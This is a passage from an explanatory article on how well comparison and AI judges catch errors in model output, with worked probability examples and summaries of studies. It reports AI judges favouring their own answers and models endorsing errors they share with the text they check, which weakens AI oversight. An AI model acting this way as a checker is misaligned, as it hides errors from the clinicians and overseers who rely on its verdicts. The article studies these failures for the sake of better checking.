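If the clinic's model had reported the sensitivity for both tests, the two passages would match and comparing them would not reveal the error. The usefulness of comparison therefore depends on how often a model makes the same error in both passages.

### When errors occur together

Take two yes-or-no uses of a concept, each wrong with probability e. The correlation between the two errors, ρ, is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the two uses are always right together or wrong together. The chance that both are wrong is

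e² + ρe(1 − e)

The first term is the chance that two independent errors coincide, and the second is what the correlation adds. If each use is wrong 10% of the time and the correlation is 0.5, both are wrong in 1% + 4.5% = 5.5% of pairs. Exactly one is wrong in 2 × (10% − 5.5%) = 9% of pairs. At least one is wrong in 14.5% of pairs, and disagreement exposes 9 ÷ 14.5, or 62%, of those. If the errors were independent, it would expose 95%.

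| Correlation | One use wrong (visible) | Both wrong (hidden) | Share of faulty pairs exposed | Both right, if they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 1% | 95% | 98.8% |
| 0.2 | 14.4% | 2.8% | 84% | 96.7% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 5.5% | 62% | 94% |
| 0.8 | 3.6% | 8.2% | 31% | 91.5% |
| 1 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 90% |

In the last row, agreement tells the reader nothing. Each use was 90% likely to be right before the comparison, and it still is.

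Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for the parallel parts of a single output, so the 0.5 is only an illustration. The correlation would be near 0 if the errors were independent slips, and closer to 1 if they came from a misconception. Comparison found few errors in the trial by Cho and colleagues, which suggests that the correlation can be high.

Comparing more parallel parts doesn't reveal a misconception that the model repeats in all of them. If the model repeats it in most of them, comparison can mislead, because the one correct part will look like the mistake, and a reader who trusts the majority would change it to match the others.

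To find a repeated error, the staff need a check that doesn't rely on another passage being right. Of 1,000 patients who take test B, 68 test positive. If 95% of those 68 were sick, about 65 patients would have the disease, but only 20 of the 1,000 do. The same check rules out 90% for test A, which would mean 88 sick patients when only 10 have the disease. Comparison also can't help when the report uses a concept only once, or when every calculation starts from the same wrong figure.

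### Consistent models and repeated mistakes

Mancoridis and Hitzig tested whether models that apply concepts consistently also make fewer mistakes. They had ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, produce something with a stated property and then judge whether it had that property. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that none of the original options is right, adds "none of the above", and then answers the new question. In others, it writes an example of a concept, or a correct answer with a deliberately flawed explanation, and then judges its own text. The model is consistent if its second response fits its first, whether or not either is correct.

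The researchers took questions from five benchmarks and had the models name the concept behind each one. Twelve kinds of test gave 3,951 test instances covering 491 concepts. Because a model could agree with itself by luck, they rescaled the results:

self-consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

On a yes-or-no test, 75% agreement becomes 0.5, and 50% becomes 0.

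Agreement varied widely between tests and between models. Across all models, it was 94% for valid examples but only 46% when a model had to recognise a gap it had left in its own explanation. GPT-5 agreed that its own non-examples were non-examples 96% of the time, compared with 28% for Mistral Large. But GPT-5 recognised its deliberately flawed explanations only 47% of the time, while the much older GPT-4o always recognised its own. Noise doesn't explain most of these differences, because when the researchers ran 200 instances five times each, an average of 92% of the runs gave the most common result.

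They then compared self-consistency with a catalogue of 215 mistakes that AI systems had made in medical conversations and that clinicians had confirmed. In one, a patient with heart disease reports chest tightness and asks whether it is anxiety. The model discusses anxiety at length and mentions emergency care only as something to seek if other symptoms appear. For each model and each of 49 medical concepts, the researchers calculated the share of the relevant mistakes that the model repeated. This gave 440 pairs of a model and a concept, which they used to estimate

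log-odds of repeating a mistake = β₀ + β₁ × exam accuracy + β₂ × self-consistency

The estimate for β₂ was 1.116, so among models with equal exam accuracy, the more consistent ones repeated more mistakes. The standard deviation of self-consistency was 0.21. An increase of that size multiplies the odds of repeating a mistake by about 1.26, which would take a model from repeating 50% of the mistakes to about 56%.

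This estimate is much less certain than you would expect from 440 observations. The p-value is below one in a million if the calculation accounts only for similarities between results for the same concept. But results from the same model are also similar, and accounting for both (two-way clustering) raises the p-value to 0.036, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.07 to 2.16. The researchers excluded Gemini 3 Pro from this analysis because its developer had discontinued access, leaving about nine models. Two-way clustering is unreliable with so few models, so the p-value of 0.036 is best treated as suggestive.

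When the researchers compared each model only with itself, the coefficient fell to 0.147 and the link was not statistically significant (p = 0.66). That estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest link in either direction. But on this evidence, knowing that a model is especially consistent about seizures, for example, doesn't help predict whether it repeats more mistakes about seizures than about asthma. The link was found across nine models, which may differ in many ways besides their consistency.

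The result also depends heavily on the test in which models must recognise a gap in their own explanation. Without it, the coefficient falls to 0.617 and the p-value rises to 0.236. Mancoridis and Hitzig point out that many of the medical mistakes are also omissions. But a model counts as consistent on this test if it recognises the gap, which should make it less likely to leave things out. The resemblance therefore doesn't explain the result.

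A tendency to say yes might explain part of this result. In all four tests of explanations, "yes" is the consistent response, so a model that approved everything would get a perfect score. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't fully separated this tendency from self-consistency. If models that readily say yes also too easily accept a patient's own account of the problem, both results could have the same cause, but that is a guess.

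The paper lists other limits. Each model named its own concepts, and some test instances didn't count because the model had failed an earlier step. The catalogue covers only known mistakes, and covers them unevenly. When each mistake is split among its concepts, about a third of the 440 pairs rest on the equivalent of one mistake or less. The study is observational, so it can't show that making a model more consistent would make it more dangerous.

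It gives the clinic's staff a reason not to choose a model for its consistency alone, but no reason to prefer an inconsistent one. In forecasting experiments by Paleka and colleagues, more consistent models tended to be more accurate, though not for every consistency rule.

### Can a model do the comparing?

Lining up twenty passages is tedious, and the staff may want to give the job to a model. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, tested how well OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol finds contradictions. They gave it news articles, encyclopedia entries and stories, some with a planted contradiction, and step-by-step reasoning that people had labelled:

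| | Documents | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Texts with a contradiction | 449 | 89 |
| Texts without one | 442 | 666 |
| Contradictions missed | 31% | 63% |
| False alarms on texts without one | 13% | 7% |
| Share of alarms that were right | about 84% | about 40% |

The last row follows from the others. Contradictions were rare in the reasoning, so even a 7% false-alarm rate produced more false alarms than correct detections. GPT-6 Sol had to give its verdict without explaining it, and might have done better if it had worked through each text first. Some of the reasoning labels also cover general incoherence, which is harder to define than a contradiction.

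A cheaper model from Perplexity that chooses between fixed verdicts found 91% of the contradictions created by adding a sentence to a document, but only 32% of those created by replacing one. An added sentence leaves the statement it contradicts in place, whereas a replacement may conflict only with what the rest of the text implies. The error on test B would probably be even harder to find, since it contradicts no other statement in the report.

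The staff couldn't use GPT-6 Sol's stated confidence to decide which verdicts to doubt either. Across the five kinds of error that Liu and colleagues tested, the model reported at least 90% confidence in 69% of its wrong decisions.

A model may also ignore a conflict unless asked to look for one. Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, gave 16 open-weight models a chain of rules such as "if X then Y" and asked whether the last item was true. Most models followed chains of up to 128 steps almost perfectly. The researchers then added a premise that contradicted an item in the middle of a five-step chain, and counted only "Indeterminate" as correct. Models without special training in reasoning scored close to zero, and those with it did better but were still unreliable.

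This test is a little unfair, because the prompt included "Indeterminate" as an option but no instruction to use it when premises conflict. In classical logic, contradictory premises imply every statement, so "True" is also defensible. The results are better evidence that models don't report a conflict unprompted than that they can't find one. The staff should therefore tell the model exactly what to compare, and ask it to quote both passages so that a person can check any conflict it reports.

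### Does a model favour its own text?

The easiest checker to choose is the model that wrote the report. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight current models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written them. For each answer, the researchers subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it from the average rank given by the other seven. A positive result means that the model ranked its own answer higher than the others did.

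All eight models favoured their own answers in the rankings, by 1.22 places on average. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Showing the authors' names reduced the average slightly, so hiding them doesn't prevent the bias. The models didn't always give their own answers higher marks, though. GPT-5.6 Terra marked its answers 0.75 points lower than the others did on a five-point scale, but still ranked them 2.22 places higher.

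A model can favour its own answers without recognising that it wrote them. If it has learned something false about a drug, it may repeat the error in its answer and then accept it when judging. It may also favour its own style. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so it isn't clear how often the models favoured the worse answer.

Other evidence suggests that self-preference is easy to overstate. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) examined questions that a judge had itself answered wrongly or less well. The paper measured how strongly the judge favoured its own answer over a better one, then repeated the measurement with an equally poor answer from another model. If the judge favoured both poor answers equally, the question's difficulty was probably the cause. About half of the earlier results the paper re-examined lost statistical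 significance under this test, which used older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of risks to children, also found no strong sign that its judges were more lenient towards models from their own family.

A wrong answer gets through the check in either case, but the cause matters when choosing a remedy. If a model favours its own text, staff can have another model check it, but another model of similar ability may also fail if the question is too hard for the first.

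### Will a second model catch the error?

A second model helps most when it makes different errors from the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from 71 models on a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but accurate models also tended to share errors when they came from different companies.

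Kim and colleagues also used some models to mark the others' answers. A judge will mark a wrong answer as correct if it would have given that answer itself, so the judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves. They underestimated the accuracy of stronger models, whose correct answers they sometimes marked as wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that judges gave higher marks to models that made similar mistakes to their own. They started from a measure of similarity that adjusts for accuracy:

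similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two models that are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions will agree 82% of the time if their errors are independent. If they actually agree 91% of the time, their similarity is 0.5, the same as the correlation in the earlier example. The researchers extended the measure to questions with several answer options and to the probabilities that models give each option.

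In one case, Qwen2.5-72B judged the small Qwen2.5-7B to be right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B only 67% of the time, although Llama was more accurate. Judges still gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves when Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. Across 130 models, the more capable ones also made mistakes that were more alike. These are correlations, and the researchers say they haven't established what causes them.

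Later results show that current models also tend to make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better response in each of 400 pairs. Each model matched the reference answer 91% to 93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. At that correlation, when one of these models is wrong, another has about a 60% chance of being wrong too, compared with about 8% if their errors were independent.

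Hossain and colleagues convert such correlations into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

By this formula, the three models provide about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. If the errors in twenty uses of a concept had a correlation of 0.5, those uses would provide about as much information as 1.9 independent ones. These figures measure how much evidence the judgments contain and don't predict how often a majority vote is right.

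Some of the correlation may come from wrong reference answers. If 3% of the reference answers were wrong, three judges that each made independent errors on 5% of pairs would appear to have an error correlation of about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of wrong reference answers and found it small, but they used weaker judges that erred on more than a third of the pairs, so a few wrong reference answers made little difference.

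Adding weaker models gives more independent evidence but not necessarily better decisions. When the researchers combined six leading models with five small open-weight ones, the effective number rose from 1.9 to 3.8. A majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a vote of GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

Even a different type of model may make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with models built to choose among fixed verdicts. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one of the fixed-verdict models. Shared training could explain this, but so could an overly literal reading of the instructions or disagreement among the human raters.

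A spreadsheet is a better check for the clinic than another chatbot, because a mistake in the spreadsheet is unlikely to have the same cause as a mistake by the model.

### Cases that really do differ

Comparison can also flag an error where there is none, as it would if test B were meant for the specialist's referred patients. The false-alarm rates that Liu and colleagues report don't cover this problem, because they come from texts without contradictions, not from pairs of similar cases that differ for a good reason.

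Correlated errors make these false alarms a larger share of the total. Suppose one pair of passages in ten differs for a good reason and both passages are right. In the other nine pairs, each use is wrong 10% of the time, and the reader flags every difference. If the errors are independent, about 62% of the flagged pairs contain an error. At a correlation of 0.5, only about 45% do, because the model produces half as many pairs with exactly one error but just as many legitimate differences. A reader who keeps finding that the differences were justified may stop investigating them.

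### Training a model to agree with itself

A developer might try to remove local inconsistencies by rewarding a model whenever its parallel answers agree. The model could earn that reward by getting both answers right or by getting both wrong in the same way. In the earlier example, if training raised the correlation from 0.5 to 1 and left the error rate at 10%, disagreements would fall from 9% of pairs to none, while pairs with two wrong answers would rise from 5.5% to 10%.

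It is a conjecture that training for consistency has this effect, and there is reason to expect a better result, because agreeing answers are more often right than single ones. At a correlation of 0.5, keeping only the agreeing pairs would reduce the share of wrong uses in the training data from 10% to 6%. A model trained on that data might make fewer slips. But the remaining errors would all be ones the model had made in both places, so training could reinforce the misconceptions that comparison already misses.

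The nearest evidence comes from Hossain and colleagues, who found that shared errors can survive when training examples are filtered to keep those that several judges agree about. When at least 20% of the labels were contaminated, small models trained on the surviving examples favoured the better response by a smaller margin. There was no clear change in how often they chose the better response, so the harm at this scale was limited.

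Goel and colleagues provide indirect evidence from an experiment in which larger models learned from the answers of smaller ones. The larger models improved more on tasks where the two had initially made different errors. This suggests that a model that learns from agreement among its own answers would have little chance to correct its misconceptions, because those answers reflect exactly the same misconceptions.

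Making a model's outputs agree after it has written them can leave errors in place, as it did when Yuan and colleagues adjusted forecasts until they were consistent. To find out whether training a model for consistency does the same, a developer would have to test it against known answers before and after the training. If disagreements became rarer but the error rate stayed the same, readers would have fewer signs that an answer might be wrong.
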